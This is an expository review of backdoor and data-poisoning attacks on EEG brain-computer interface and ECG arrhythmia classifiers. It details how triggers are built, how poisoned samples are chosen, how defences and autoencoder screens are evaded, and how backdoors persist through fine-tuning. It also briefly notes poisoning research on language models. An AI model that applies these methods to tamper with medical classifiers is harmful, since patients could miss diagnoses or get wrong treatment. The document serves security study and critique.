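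With EEGNet, random choices, which involve no such tuning, achieved attack success rates of 77% on emotion recognition, 86% on motor imagery and 72% on epilepsy, compared with 86%, 100% and 94% for the learned choices. Most of the attack's strength therefore comes from altering the spectrum consistently rather than from choosing where to alter it.

The attacker doesn't need to know which classifier the victim will use. Liu and colleagues learned the electrodes and frequencies with one network and used them to attack another. The attack success rate was at most seven percentage points lower than when both networks were the same.

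### How well Professor X worked

Liu and colleagues used three datasets and cut all of them into one-second trials:

- *Emotion recognition:* 15 people watched film clips meant to make them feel happy, neutral or sad, while 62 electrodes recorded their EEG.
- *Motor imagery:* nine people imagined moving the left hand, right hand, feet or tongue, with 22 electrodes.
- *Epilepsy:* 23 children with seizures that were hard to treat provided recordings from before, during and after seizures, and from periods well away from any seizure. The researchers used the 23 channels that the recordings had in common.

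As in the pulse experiments, the poisoned data came from one person and the test data from another. For the epilepsy data, the researchers divided the 41,336 trials into ten groups and treated each group as one person, so those results may not show how the attack would work on a new patient.

The classifiers were EEGNet, DeepCNN and an LSTM, a network that reads a signal step by step and carries information forward. The main results, at a stated poisoning ratio of 40%, were:

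| Task | Model | Clean accuracy without poison | Clean accuracy with poison | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | EEGNet | 47.7% | 53.5% | 85.7% |
| Emotion | DeepCNN | 49.7% | 53.4% | 83.2% |
| Emotion | LSTM | 50.6% | 51.9% | 95.4% |
| Motor imagery | EEGNet | 32.7% | 32.3% | 100% |
| Motor imagery | DeepCNN | 30.1% | 31.5% | 100% |
| Motor imagery | LSTM | 26.4% | 26.4% | 96.6% |
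| Epilepsy | EEGNet | 50.8% | 47.7% | 94.4% |
| Epilepsy | DeepCNN | 44.3% | 46.9% | 82.8% |
| Epilepsy | LSTM | 46.2% | 44.4% | 86.5% |

Poisoning raised clean accuracy in several rows, most clearly for the emotion task. This is plausible for a clean-label attack because each poisoned trial is also an extra, correctly labeled training example.

The attack success rates are not directly comparable with those for the pulse. Liu and colleagues added every trigger to every test trial, including the trigger for the trial's own class, so a model that ignored the triggers would still score 33.3% with three classes and 25% with four. If we assume that the attack always succeeded when the target was the true class, we can calculate a minimum success rate for trials from other classes. This correction is small when the reported rate is high. For EEGNet, 85.7% on emotion becomes at least 79%, and 94.4%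 on epilepsy becomes at least 93%.

A more important problem is that Liu and colleagues do not appear to have tested clean models on trials containing the trigger, as Meng and colleagues did with their pulses. They list attack success rates of exactly 33.3% and 25.0% for all their clean models, which is what the scoring rule gives when trials carry no trigger. The seizure trigger is a real seizure recording, and adding 80% of its amplitude at half the electrodes could make a calm trial somewhat resemble a seizure, even for a model without a backdoor. Some of the attack's success could therefore come from genuine features of the target class.

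The poisoning ratio is also puzzling. The paper defines it as the number of poisoned trials divided by the size of the training set, and takes all the poisoned trials from one person. In the emotion data, one person's trials are only about a twelfth of those from the people used for training, so reaching 40% would mean using each trial several times. Alternatively, 40% may be the share of that person's trials that the researchers poisoned, in which case the attack needs far fewer poisoned trials than 40% of the training set.

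With the ratio at 5%, Professor X's attack success rate against EEGNet was 57% on emotion, 100% on motor imagery and 67% on epilepsy, compared with 34%, 79% and 40% for the pulses. Professor X also did better than the pulses in most of the main tests, though not against DeepCNN on epilepsy, where the pulses reached 88.5%. But the comparison put the pulses at a disadvantage, because Liu and colleagues gave each class a pulse of a different height, whereas Meng and colleagues had used waveforms with clearly different shapes.

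The perfect scores on motor imagery deserve some doubt. When Liu and colleagues varied the share of electrodes they altered, the attack success rate on motor imagery was 36.7% for every share from 10% to 100%, even though altering half the electrodes had given a 100% success rate in the main test. Clean accuracy in these later tests was 23.5%, which is below chance. The epilepsy results look more sensible, with the attack success rate rising from 81% when a tenth of the electrodes carried the trigger to 98% when all of them did.

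Song, He and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonEEG*, describe a simpler version with one target class. It has the same three stages and also uses reinforcement learning to choose its electrodes and frequency bands. They report that it was effective and hard to notice in emotion recognition and motor imagery tasks. All four researchers also worked on Professor X, so their study isn't an independent check.

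### Filters, defences and the human eye

Professor X's reward favors high frequencies, which ordinary EEG processing often removes. Liu and colleagues tested the attack after removing frequencies above 30 Hz, after removing those below 20 Hz, and after reducing the sampling rate. Its success rate stayed at about 82% or higher in every test.

Spreading the trigger across the spectrum was essential. When the researchers left out the reward for widely spaced frequencies and removed everything above 30 Hz, the attack success rate fell to exactly chance on all three datasets. Without that reward, the attack on the epilepsy data failed with no filter but succeeded 86% of the time after the researchers removed the low frequencies, an odd result that the paper's explanation doesn't account for.

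In these tests, the classifier trained on filtered data and could learn whatever remained of the trigger, so a backdoor could survive the designer's preprocessing. The tests don't show whether a trigger could pass through electrodes and an amplifier.

Liu and colleagues also tried four defences from research on image classifiers:

| Defence | What it looks for | Result against Professor X |
|---|---|---|
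| Neural Cleanse | an unusually small alteration that sends inputs to one class | did not flag the poisoned models |
| STRIP | predictions that stay confident after mixing the input with other data | confidence was similar with and without the trigger |
| Spectral Signature | poisoned samples that stand apart inside the network | no clear separation between 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned trials |
| Fine-Pruning | neurons that are inactive on clean data, which it removes | attack success fell little until it had removed about 70% of them |

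Neural Cleanse's failure is unsurprising because it works best on small triggers, such as a sticker in the corner of a photograph, whereas Professor X alters the signal from half the electrodes over the whole trial.

To show whether a person would notice the trigger, the researchers plotted epilepsy trials before and after adding it. The two traces nearly coincide when the reward for high frequencies is used, but the change is obvious without it. A test in which neurologists tried to pick out the altered recordings would be stronger evidence, especially for seizures, whose shapes they know well.

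### Spatialspectral-Backdoor

*Spatialspectral-Backdoor* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also combines a trigger in the frequency spectrum with a choice of channels. It reports an average attack success rate of 97.12% and a clean accuracy of 85.16% on data from BCI competitions.

The pulse and Professor X studies used weak classifiers, which may have made the attacks easier. An attack that works 97% of the time on a classifier with 85% accuracy suggests that more accurate classifiers are also vulnerable.

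A comparison with Professor X's 32% on motor imagery would be misleading, though, because clean accuracy depends heavily on the number of classes and on whether the model has seen the test person's data. An average can also hide weak results on individual datasets. Li, Huang and four colleagues wrote the paper, and some of them also worked on *Multi-Scale Shapley Adaptation Pruning*, a defence that tries to remove EEG backdoors by cutting parts out of the network.

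### Can the trigger come from outside the software?

All these designs poison the training data in much the same way, by altering stored recordings. They differ from the pulse during use, when the attacker has to alter a live signal. An outside source would then have to add the difference between the triggered signal and the original.

The difference between the triggered and clean EEG is the pulse train $N(t)$ for the pulse, and $(W - I)\,x(t)$ for a spatial filter, where $I$ is the identity matrix. For Professor X, it is a wave at each chosen frequency, in phase with the patient's own activity and with amplitude $\alpha(A_{\text{trigger}} - A_{\text{trial}})$. This amplitude is negative where the patient's activity is stronger than the trigger's, so the added wave would have to cancel part of the EEG.

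The four constraints that Wu and colleagues identified for attacks on live EEG make the comparison clearer:

| | Pulse | Spatial filter | Professor X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the added signal the same in every trial? | yes | no | no |
| Can it be the same in every channel? | yes | no | no |
| Must the attacker see the whole trial first? | no | no | yes |
| Must the attacker know where the trial starts? | no | no | yes, to edit the piece that the classifier receives |

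Of the three triggers, only the pulse could plausibly be generated by a source outside the device without reading the EEG. The spatial filter needs only the current voltage on every channel, so a component between the electrodes and the classifier could apply it continuously. Conductive gel that spreads between two electrodes also mixes their signals, but it makes the two signals more alike and wouldn't reproduce the weights in a random matrix.

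Professor X requires more of an attacker, whose software must wait for the trial to end, transform it, change the amplitudes and transform it back before the classifier receives it. Liu and colleagues mention the extra computing time as a limitation, but the need to intercept the trial is a greater obstacle. An attacker might try to imitate the trigger from outside with a few steady sine waves at high frequencies, where the patient's own EEG is weak. That would differ from the attack Liu and colleagues tested, because steady waves wouldn't stay in phase with the EEG.

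Spatialspectral-Backdoor has the same difficulty if, like Professor X, it computes its spectral change from the trial. Selecting channels would add a second difficulty, because an outside field tends to reach many electrodes at once.

An attacker who controls the whole device has no need for a trigger that requires access to the software, because they can change the classifier's answer directly. Such a trigger could be useful to the supplier of an amplifier's firmware or a signal-processing library, who may be able to alter the EEG before it reaches the classifier without having access to the resulting commands. A slightly different filter matrix would also look much less suspicious in a code review than an instruction to turn a wheelchair. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* also points out that applying a trigger during signal processing increases the number of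 components through which an attack could enter.

Data owners who use triggers don't have to deliver them live. Liu and colleagues suggest that a company selling an EEG dataset could put a different set of triggers in each customer's copy. If a competitor's model later responded to one customer's triggers, the company would know whose copy had leaked. It could run that test with stored recordings if the competitor's model accepts them.

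## Poisoned EEG datasets and pretrained models

Calibrating a BCI to a new user is slow and unpleasant because the user has to record labelled examples. They may have to repeat this later, since EEG also changes from one session to the next. With transfer learning, the developer shortens or removes calibration by training a model on other people's recordings and then adapting it to the new user.

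Those recordings often come from public datasets. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* notes that labelled neural data is expensive to collect, and that developers without a background in neuroscience have a strong incentive to reuse other people's datasets, software and trained models. None of these is guaranteed to be free of tampering.

### A poisoned dataset for download

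Jiang and colleagues studied an attacker who exploits this reliance by offering a poisoned dataset for download. The attacker again uses the pulse as the trigger and adds it to every channel. Because the attacker controls the whole dataset, they can poison trials from anyone in it, whereas all the poisoned data in the earlier pulse experiments came from one volunteer.

Before training, the developer aligns the recordings so that different people's data look more alike. Jiang and colleagues used Euclidean alignment, which computes each person's average covariance matrix $\bar R$ (how strongly each channel varies, and how the channels vary together) and replaces every trial $X$ with

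$$\hat X = \bar R^{-1/2} X.$$

This only mixes channels at the same moment, so it doesn't destroy the trigger. A pulse that was equally high in every channel comes out with a different height in each, and these heights vary from person to person. Its timing and shape don't change, so a network can still learn them.

### Which trials to poison

More poison makes the trigger easier to learn and the tampering easier to find. Jiang and colleagues therefore looked for the trials that would help the attacker most. They adapted ideas from active learning, a way to save labelling effort by asking people to label only the most useful examples. Their four basic rules are:

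- *Maximum diversity:* measure the distance from each trial to its nearest neighbour, and pick the trials with the largest distances.
- *Representativeness and diversity:* sort the trials into as many clusters as there will be poisoned trials, and pick the one nearest the centre of each cluster. This covers the data without choosing freak recordings.
- *Minimum uncertainty:* train a classifier on the clean data, and pick the trials that it most confidently places outside the target class.
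- *Minimum model change:* pick the trials that would change this classifier's parameters least if it trained on them with their true labels.

The last two rules are closely related. For a simple two-class classifier, a trial $x$ causes a change of roughly $(f(x) - y)\,x$, where $f(x)$ is the predicted probability of the target class and $y$ is the true label. Since $y$ is 0 for every candidate, the change is small when the classifier is confident that the trial is outside the target class, or when the trial's features are small. Trials that the classifier is confident about may also resemble one another, so two combined rules each add the diversity score to one of these two rules.

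Active learning normally selects the examples a model is least confident about, but the attacker selects the ones it is most confident about. Jiang and colleagues reason that if the trigger can change the model's prediction on these examples, it can probably do so on the rest. Choosing them may also help because a model can fit a false label on a borderline trial by moving its decision boundary slightly, without using the trigger. That doesn't work for a trial that clearly belongs to the other class, because many similar clean trials carry the correct label, which leaves the trigger as the best clue to the false one.

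This choice could also expose the attacker, because it favours the trials whose labels are most obviously wrong. The trigger has little effect on a clean model, so a developer who ran a classifier trained on trusted data would see it confidently predict different labels for those trials. Jiang and colleagues didn't test such a check.

### Results on four datasets

The researchers used the P300 and error-related datasets from the pulse study and two motor imagery datasets, one of nine people and one of seven, for distinguishing imagined left-hand movements from right-hand ones. They attacked EEGNet, DeepCNN and ShallowCNN, which has a single convolutional block. They treated each person in turn as the new user, used the others' data for training, and repeated the whole procedure five times.

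The trigger was a 200-millisecond pulse repeated every second, with a random phase in each poisoned trial. The poisoning ratio was 5%, or about 58 trials in the first motor imagery dataset. Jiang and colleagues calculated the attack success rate using only trials that the model had classified correctly before they added the trigger. The same rule would explain why the baselines were so low in the group's earlier pulse study.

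These are the attack success rates, averaged over the four datasets:

| How the attacker chose the trials | EEGNet | DeepCNN | ShallowCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 1.8% | 0.7% | 5.0% |
| At random | 82.8% | 68.1% | 27.0% |
| Maximum diversity | 87.4% | 82.8% | 50.6% |
| Representativeness and diversity | 89.0% | 86.4% | 57.9% |
| Minimum uncertainty | 91.2% | 86.6% | 46.1% |
| Minimum model change | 92.3% | 88.5% | 48.8% |
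| Uncertainty plus diversity | 92.6% | 89.0% | 61.9% |
| Model change plus diversity | 92.7% | 88.9% | 62.3% |

Average clean accuracy stayed between 65% and 69%. The selection rules helped most where poisoning random trials worked poorly, and their advantage shrank as the poisoning ratio rose towards 10%, so they matter mainly to an attacker who wants to poison very little of the data. The attacker doesn't have to guess which network the developer will use, because in tests with 10% poisoning, trials chosen with one network also worked against the others.

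Jiang and colleagues attribute ShallowCNN's resistance to its small capacity for memorising the trigger. Their tests of other triggers suggest that this is only part of the reason, since the small network could evidently learn some triggers well. A sine wave, a sawtooth and a "random pulse" that switches on and off irregularly generally worked better than the regular pulse. With randomly chosen trials, the random pulse succeeded against ShallowCNN 74% to 90% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 5% to 38% for the regular pulse.

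In the motor imagery tests, the researchers probably added the triggers after filtering the data, which an attacker at the electrodes couldn't do. The filter kept only frequencies from 8 to 30 Hz, so it should have removed nearly all of the sine wave, which repeated once a second. Yet the sine wave attack succeeded against EEGNet 98% and 92% of the time on the two motor imagery datasets, again with randomly chosen trials. The regular pulse's results on these datasets are also in doubt, because almost 90% of its power, apart from the constant offset, lies below 5 Hz.

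The attack had mixed results against traditional methods. Against common spatial patterns with a support vector machine, a standard classifier, no rule for selecting poison samples succeeded more than 0.4% of the time. Against xDAWN with the same classifier, randomly chosen poison samples succeeded 92% of the time on the P300 data but only 32% on the error-related data.

### What survives further training

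The main tests used no labelled data from the new user. A developer who has some can fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on that person's clean trials. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned every layer with 20% of the new user's trials. The table shows the attack success rate before and after, with the attacker choosing trials by model change plus diversity:

| Dataset | EEGNet | DeepCNN | ShallowCNN |
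|---|---|---|---|
| P300 | 93.2% → 21.9% | 92.9% → 12.1% | 50.4% → 0.5% |
| Error-related negativity | 94.0% → 80.1% | 92.4% → 73.4% | 77.1% → 59.6% |
| Motor imagery, nine people | 98.9% → 90.4% | 85.2% → 39.0% | 29.9% → 17.2% |
| Motor imagery, seven people | 84.8% → 82.3% | 85.0% → 50.2% | 92.0% → 71.8% |

Jiang and colleagues suggest that the backdoor faded most where the pulse was smallest, on P300 and the first motor imagery dataset. The amount of clean data probably mattered too. Twenty per cent of one person's trials is about 660 in the P300 data, but only 68 in the error-related data and 29 and 40 in the motor imagery datasets. The short calibration that transfer learning is meant to allow may therefore leave much of the backdoor in place. The choice of which trials to poison also made more difference after fine-tuning. EEGNet's average success rate was then 48% with random poisoning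 and 69% with the best selection rule.

Data augmentation, which developers often use to enlarge a training set with altered copies of its trials, gave little protection. The researchers tried copies with added noise, a different scale, shifted frequencies or weakened channels. The poisoned originals stayed in the training set, so the model could still learn from them. Frequency shifts weakened the attack on DeepCNN from 79% to 49% on P300 with random poisoning, but several kinds of augmentation made ShallowCNN more vulnerable on the same data.

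The attack transferred much less successfully to a different task. The downloaded data recorded imagined left-hand and right-hand movements, while the new user imagined moving the right hand or the tongue. Even at a 20% poisoning rate, the attack succeeded only 19% to 29% of the time against EEGNet and DeepCNN, and 5% to 11% against ShallowCNN. Jiang and colleagues list no results for unpoisoned models in this test, so it is unclear how much the backdoor contributed to these rates.

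They suspect the alignment method, which computes a separate matrix for each class to make the downloaded trials resemble the new user's. The method transforms the downloaded trials but not the new user's, so the trigger the model learns no longer matches the one it receives in use.

### Foundation models as carriers

Developers can also download a model that someone else has trained. *Bridging Brain with Foundation Models through Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) defines a brain foundation model as a large network pretrained on brain recordings from many people, tasks and datasets. The model's makers may release its trained parameters in a file called a checkpoint, which other developers adapt to their own tasks.

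LaBraM (Large Brain Model) is a prominent example. According to *AdaBrain-Bench* (2025), its makers pretrained it on about 2,500 hours of EEG from around 20 datasets. They converted short patches of EEG into a limited set of codes, hid some of the patches and trained the network to predict the missing codes. This method needs no labels, so the training dataset can be very large. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) describes another model trained on about 60,000 hours of EEG from 92 datasets and 25,000 people.

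Many projects depend on the same few pretrained checkpoints. LaBraM comes in three sizes, but *MAGE* (2026) reports that only the smallest, with 5.8 million parameters, has a public checkpoint. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) uses a copy loaded through Braindecode, a software library, which adds another supplier that users have to trust. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares six EEG foundation models, all started from public checkpoints.

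*Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* names LaBraM when it warns of a "growing and currently unaddressed attack surface". The warning concerns backdoors that enter when a compiler turns a model into a runnable program, and direct changes to the model's parameters. The survey argues that both are well established in machine learning and apply to any BCI that uses it, but it gives no EEG example.

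The survey also cites research on large language models in which the number of poisoned samples needed for an attack stayed nearly constant as the models and datasets grew. If the same were true of EEG, poisoning a dataset of 60,000 hours would take hardly more samples than poisoning a small one. The survey notes that the finding may not apply to neural data but advises developers to assume it does. Jiang and colleagues' experiments can't show whether it applies, because they varied the share of poisoned trials in small datasets, not the size of the datasets.

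The survey describes a related attack through federated learning, in which participants keep their recordings private and send only model updates to a central server. A malicious participant could send an update that plants a backdoor. Updates from honest participants vary widely, so the malicious one might not stand out.

A search of published work found no demonstrated backdoor in an EEG foundation model, but it may have missed one. The methods that work on ordinary EEG classifiers don't carry over directly, because pretraining has no class labels for the attacker to change. An attacker would have to make the trigger produce a distinctive output inside the network and hope that the final classifier linked this output to an answer useful to the attacker.

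Researchers have planted backdoors in pretrained models for signals other than EEG. *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (2026) reports a backdoor in audio models that still worked after another developer had fine-tuned them for a task unknown to the attacker. *BadTime* (2025) describes BackTransfer, an earlier attack that used triangular waves as triggers in pretrained time-series classifiers and carried over to later tasks. *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* (2020) demonstrates a backdoor made by altering the parameters of a downloaded ECG model.

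The closest result for EEG is an evasion attack. In *SW-ProxyCE*, Cong, Liu and Wu (2026) used public checkpoints to attack private models built on them. Their attacker has the checkpoint and 20 labelled trials per class, but can't see or query the private model. For each class, the attacker averages the checkpoint's outputs into a prototype, then changes a trial so that the checkpoint's output moves away from the prototype of the trial's true class. No value changes by more than a tenth of the channel's standard deviation.

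With LaBraM on four-class motor imagery from new people, this cut accuracy from 48.0% to 23.6%, about chance, when the private model's developer kept the checkpoint's parameters fixed and trained only a new final layer. When the developer fine-tuned all the parameters, accuracy fell from 52.3% to 37.0%. Across three general-purpose checkpoints and three tasks, accuracy fell by an average of 32 percentage points with fixed parameters and 14 with full fine-tuning.

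Private models evidently inherit weaknesses from the public pretrained model, and full fine-tuning reduces these weaknesses without removing them. A planted backdoor might last longer or fade faster, since an attacker could design it to survive fine-tuning, whereas the evasion attack was not designed to do so. Full fine-tuning also raised clean accuracy on new people in all ten of Cong and colleagues' comparisons, which gives developers another reason to use it.

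Developers may not need a foundation model. *EEG-FM-Audit* (2026) compares four foundation models with five conventional ones on three public datasets, and finds that well-tuned conventional models can match or beat them with far fewer parameters. Conventional models still need labelled EEG, so a poisoned dataset is still a risk.

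## Backdoored ECG arrhythmia classifiers

A developer who downloads a pretrained model usually can't tell whether someone has tampered with its parameters. In *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models*, Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2020) used such tampering to plant a backdoor that makes an ECG classifier label abnormal heartbeats as normal. In *SoK*, a review of the security of healthcare AI, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024) poisoned the training data of an arrhythmia classifier so that it would label other recordings as atrial fibrillation.

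### Changing a network without its training data

Wang and colleagues call the downloaded network the Teacher and the network that a developer makes from it the Student. The developer copies the Teacher's early layers into the Student, freezes them so that further training doesn't change them, and trains only the later layers on local data.

The frozen layers turn an ECG into internal features, and the later layers use those features to choose a label. If a tampered Teacher produces the same features for an abnormal beat with the trigger as for a normal beat, the later layers can't distinguish the two beats, however carefully the developer trained them.

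The attacker needs the Teacher's parameters and some public ECGs, but not the data that the Teacher's makers used. Wang and colleagues assumed this because labelled medical data is hard to get. The attack has three steps.

**Choosing neurons.** The attacker runs clean ECGs through the network and ranks its neurons by average activity. They then remove neurons one by one, starting with the least active, and track the network's accuracy. The attack uses the neurons removed while accuracy is between 90% and 70%. Their activity on clean ECGs is low enough that further training should hardly change them. But a defender who removes inactive neurons to eliminate a backdoor would probably stop before reaching them, because accuracy would already have fallen too far. The attacker also retrains the original network on clean data to confirm that the chosen neurons' weights change by no more than 10%.

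**Making the trigger.** The attacker picks a short window of the ECG, fills it with random values and adjusts them step by step to reduce

$$0.7\sum_j (v_j - n_j)^2 + 0.3\,E.$$

Here $n_j$ is the activation of chosen neuron $j$, and $v_j$ is the attacker's target value for it. $E$ is the error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary ECGs rebuilds them well but rebuilds unfamiliar signals badly, so a developer can use it to screen out suspicious inputs. Including $E$ favours triggers that would pass such a screen.

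The attacker now retrains part of the network to connect the chosen neurons to the label "normal", which requires training examples. To make them, the attacker averages many public ECG segments and adjusts the average until the network is almost certain that the signal belongs to a particular class, then repeats this for every class. The training set includes each synthetic signal twice, once unchanged with its own label and once with the trigger and the label "normal".

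The attacker retrains only some of the weights between the chosen neurons and the output: those that are among both the 30% with the most influence on triggered inputs and the 30% with the least influence on clean ones. The attacker removes dormant neurons before retraining and restores them afterwards, so the finished network has its original structure and most of its original weights.

### Abnormal beats read as normal

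Wang and colleagues tested the attack on 44 recordings from the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, which contain 100,389 heartbeats in five groups. They used a network designed for images, so they turned the ECGs into images. One version of the classifier received a picture of the trace, and the other received a square grid in which each pixel was a voltage from the heartbeat.

| Input to the network | Clean accuracy with the backdoor | Attack success rate, original data | Attack success rate, "external" data |
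|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of voltages | 90.8% | 91.3% | 98.4% |
| Picture of the trace | 78.2% | 94.7% | 99.8% |

The backdoor lowered clean accuracy by 1.5% on the voltage grids and 2.8% on the pictures, relative to the untampered networks. The abstract's claim that the attack maintains "97.2% classification accuracy" on time series refers to this comparison, not to the share of beats the network labelled correctly.

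The "external" ECG data was the remaining 20% of the same database, so the high success rates there don't show that the attack would work on another hospital's recordings. The attack also worked better on this data than on the original 80%, which is a little surprising. The network may have classified the beats it was trained on with higher confidence, making them harder for the trigger to override.

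In a further test on pictures of the trace, the attack success rate on the original data was 93.3% with the selected neurons and 45.1% with random ones. The autoencoder term in the trigger's formula mattered about as much as the choice of neurons. When the developer screened inputs with an autoencoder, a trigger made without that term succeeded only 45.4% of the time on ECG data and never on photographs of faces. Wang and colleagues suggest that the ECG attack was less affected because heart signals are noisy, which helps to hide a trigger.

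The attack on an ECG network took a little over half an hour on a machine with four graphics cards, including 26 minutes of retraining. This is fast enough that an attacker could tamper with many different models.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the danger with paced beats and ventricular escape beats that the network labels as normal once they carry the trigger. A pacemaker sets off a paced beat. A ventricular escape beat is a late backup beat that starts in the heart's lower chambers when the usual signal doesn't arrive. A classifier that labeled such beats as normal could hide a serious fault in the heart's own electrical system.

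The experiments don't show how often this happened, because the success rates combine all the abnormal beats. The test may not have included paced beats. The full database has 48 recordings, and researchers commonly leave out the four with paced beats, which would explain why 44 remained. There is also no result for triggered beats on an untampered network. The image-based network got more than a fifth of its labels wrong, so it may have labeled some abnormal beats normal even without a trigger. Ordinary errors could hardly account for success rates above 90%, but they do mean the backdoor's effect was smaller than those rates.

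The attack also relies on the developer keeping the Teacher's early layers frozen. Wang and colleagues say the risk is to developers who use a tampered Teacher without fine-tuning it on a large amount of data.

### A cosine wave in the training data

Chang and colleagues considered an attacker who knows nothing about the network but can change some of its training data and, later, the recordings it classifies. Malware in a hospital's data storage could provide both kinds of access. The attacker would then insert the trigger directly into stored files, so it would not pass through electrodes or an amplifier.

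They used the public data from the 2017 PhysioNet challenge, 8,528 single-lead ECGs from a handheld monitor. Each recording is labelled as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythm or noise. The victim model was a 13-layer convolutional network that had won the challenge. Without poisoning, its test accuracy was 85.08%. The trigger was a short cosine wave, and the target class was atrial fibrillation.

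| Share of training data poisoned | Length of trigger, as a share of the recording | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0% |
| 5% | 2% | 97.67% |
| 10% | 5% | nearly 100% |

With 5% poisoning and the shorter trigger, clean accuracy fell to 83.05%. A drop of two percentage points would be hard to notice unless the developer had also trained a network on clean data.

The monitor took 300 samples a second, so a 30-second recording contains 9,000. A trigger that fills 2% of the recording covers 180 samples, or 0.6 seconds, which is less than the time between two beats at a resting heart rate of 75 beats a minute. The longer trigger lasts 1.5 seconds. If the shorter trigger always fills 2% of a recording, it lasts only 0.18 seconds in the shortest recordings, which are nine seconds long.

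Chang and colleagues give the wave's amplitude as 25 but attach no unit, so its height is uncertain. They may have meant the unit in which the challenge's files store voltage, which appears to be the microvolt. The wave would then be 25 microvolts high, about a fortieth of the tallest spike in a normal heartbeat. It seems unlikely that they rescaled each recording to a standard deviation of one before adding the wave, because an amplitude of 25 would then be much larger than the heartbeat, and the poisoned recording they plotted closely resembles a normal one.

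The 0% result is useful because Chang and colleagues report no test of the trigger on a network trained only on clean data. At 1% poisoning, the training data contained the trigger, but the network hadn't learned to respond to it. The trigger had no effect, so the cosine wave doesn't seem to resemble atrial fibrillation, and the success at 5% must come almost entirely from the backdoor. The test must also have left out recordings of real atrial fibrillation, since the network would surely have labelled some of those correctly.

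The attack goes from useless to almost certain to succeed between poisoning ratios of 1% and 5%, or between at most about 85 and at most about 430 recordings. The pulse attack on the P300 data needed less poisoned data, with a success rate of 80% at a ratio of 1%, but the two attacks are hard to compare because their data, triggers and networks differ.

Wang and colleagues attacked ECG classifiers with backdoors in 2020, and another group included heartbeats in a wider study of backdoors in 2022. Chang and colleagues later presented their own experiment as the pioneering study of backdoors on ECG data. It was not the first, but it adds evidence about whole recordings from a portable monitor, and the attack needed only a simple trigger and no knowledge of the network.

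### When hospitals train a model together

Federated learning lets hospitals train a shared ECG model without exchanging patients' recordings. The central server averages the hospitals' updates but never receives the ECGs, so it can't check the recordings for poisoning.

Chang and colleagues simulated this with 100 hospitals, using the same network, data and type of trigger. In each of 100 rounds, the server picked 20 hospitals at random, and each of those updated the model twice on its own data. The researchers varied the number of malicious hospitals and the share of its own data that each one poisoned. These are the attack success rates:

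| Malicious hospitals | 10% of their data poisoned | 20% poisoned | 40% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 22.8% | 42.3% | 60.3% |
| 30 of 100 | 24.2% | 33.9% | 65.4% |
| 50 of 100 | 17.0% | 47.9% | 71.0% |

The attack's success rises consistently with the share of poisoned data, but not with the number of malicious hospitals. With 10% of their data poisoned, 50 malicious hospitals were less successful than 20, and with 20% poisoned, 30 were less successful than 20. Chang and colleagues nevertheless report a consistent rise with both.

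Attacks seem to succeed more often when the poisoned data is concentrated in fewer hospitals. When 20 hospitals each poisoned 40% of their data, the attack succeeded 60.3% of the time. When 50 hospitals each poisoned 20%, it succeeded 47.9% of the time, even though more of the total data was poisoned (10% rather than 8%, assuming every hospital holds the same amount).

Averaging also appears to weaken the backdoor. When 50 hospitals each poisoned 10% of their data, so that 5% of all the data was poisoned, the attack worked 17% of the time, compared with 97.67% for the same share in ordinary training. However, the federated model had also learned its proper task less well, with an accuracy of 70.2% without poisoning. Longer training might have strengthened the backdoor too.

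The lowest success rates are hard to interpret without a baseline. With 50 malicious hospitals and 10% poisoning, the model was right about 64% of the time. If it spread its errors evenly over the three wrong labels, it would mislabel about 12% of the other recordings as atrial fibrillation without any trigger, so most of the 17% success rate could be ordinary error. But if the researchers tested only recordings that the model had first classified correctly, the baseline would be close to zero and even 17% would be a real effect.

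Clean accuracy also varied oddly. It was 71.1% and 70.6% in two of the poisoned tests, slightly higher than without poison, but 60.3% in another that had fewer malicious hospitals. Chance differences between runs may be as large as the effects the table is meant to show. The clearest result is that the attack success rate was between 60% and 71% when malicious hospitals poisoned 40% of their data, but this required at least a fifth of all the hospitals to take part. The experiment didn't test the case where only one hospital is compromised, which is probably the more realistic threat.

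### A missed arrhythmia or a false alarm

*ECGadv* (2019), a study of evasion attacks, describes the possible consequences of each kind of wrong label. If the software labels an arrhythmia as normal, the patient may miss the best time for treatment. If it labels a healthy patient's ECG as abnormal, the patient may have unnecessary consultations and treatment, which wastes money and could be used for fraud.

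A missed diagnosis of atrial fibrillation can leave a patient unprotected against stroke, while a false diagnosis can lead to treatment with blood-thinning drugs, which sometimes cause dangerous bleeding. Stroke is usually the worse outcome, but the chance of either harm depends on what happens after the ECG is classified.

Where clinicians review the output, Wang and colleagues' attack is more dangerous than Chang and colleagues' because it causes a false "normal" rather than a false alarm. A cardiologist who checks the recording after a false alarm expects to see irregular beats and no small wave before each one, and a 0.6-second ripple on a regular rhythm would produce neither sign. A false "normal" gives nobody a reason to look, and a monitor worn for a day records around 100,000 beats, far too many for a person to check every one that the software has passed as normal.

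Attackers may find ways to make false alarms more convincing. Jia and Liao (2025), in *SCAR*, argue that clinicians easily dismiss the barely visible alterations typical of these attacks as technical artefacts. They designed an evasion attack that changes the shape of the ECG to imitate disease, and it succeeded 82% of the time on the network they used to develop it. An attacker could try to use such changes as a backdoor trigger, but a trigger that looks like disease is less useful for hiding an arrhythmia.

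A false alarm can be just as serious in a device that acts without review. The implanted defibrillator in Wu and colleagues' example would deliver a painful shock before a cardiologist saw the ECG. Frequent false alarms can also do harm on a hospital ward, because staff may start to ignore them.

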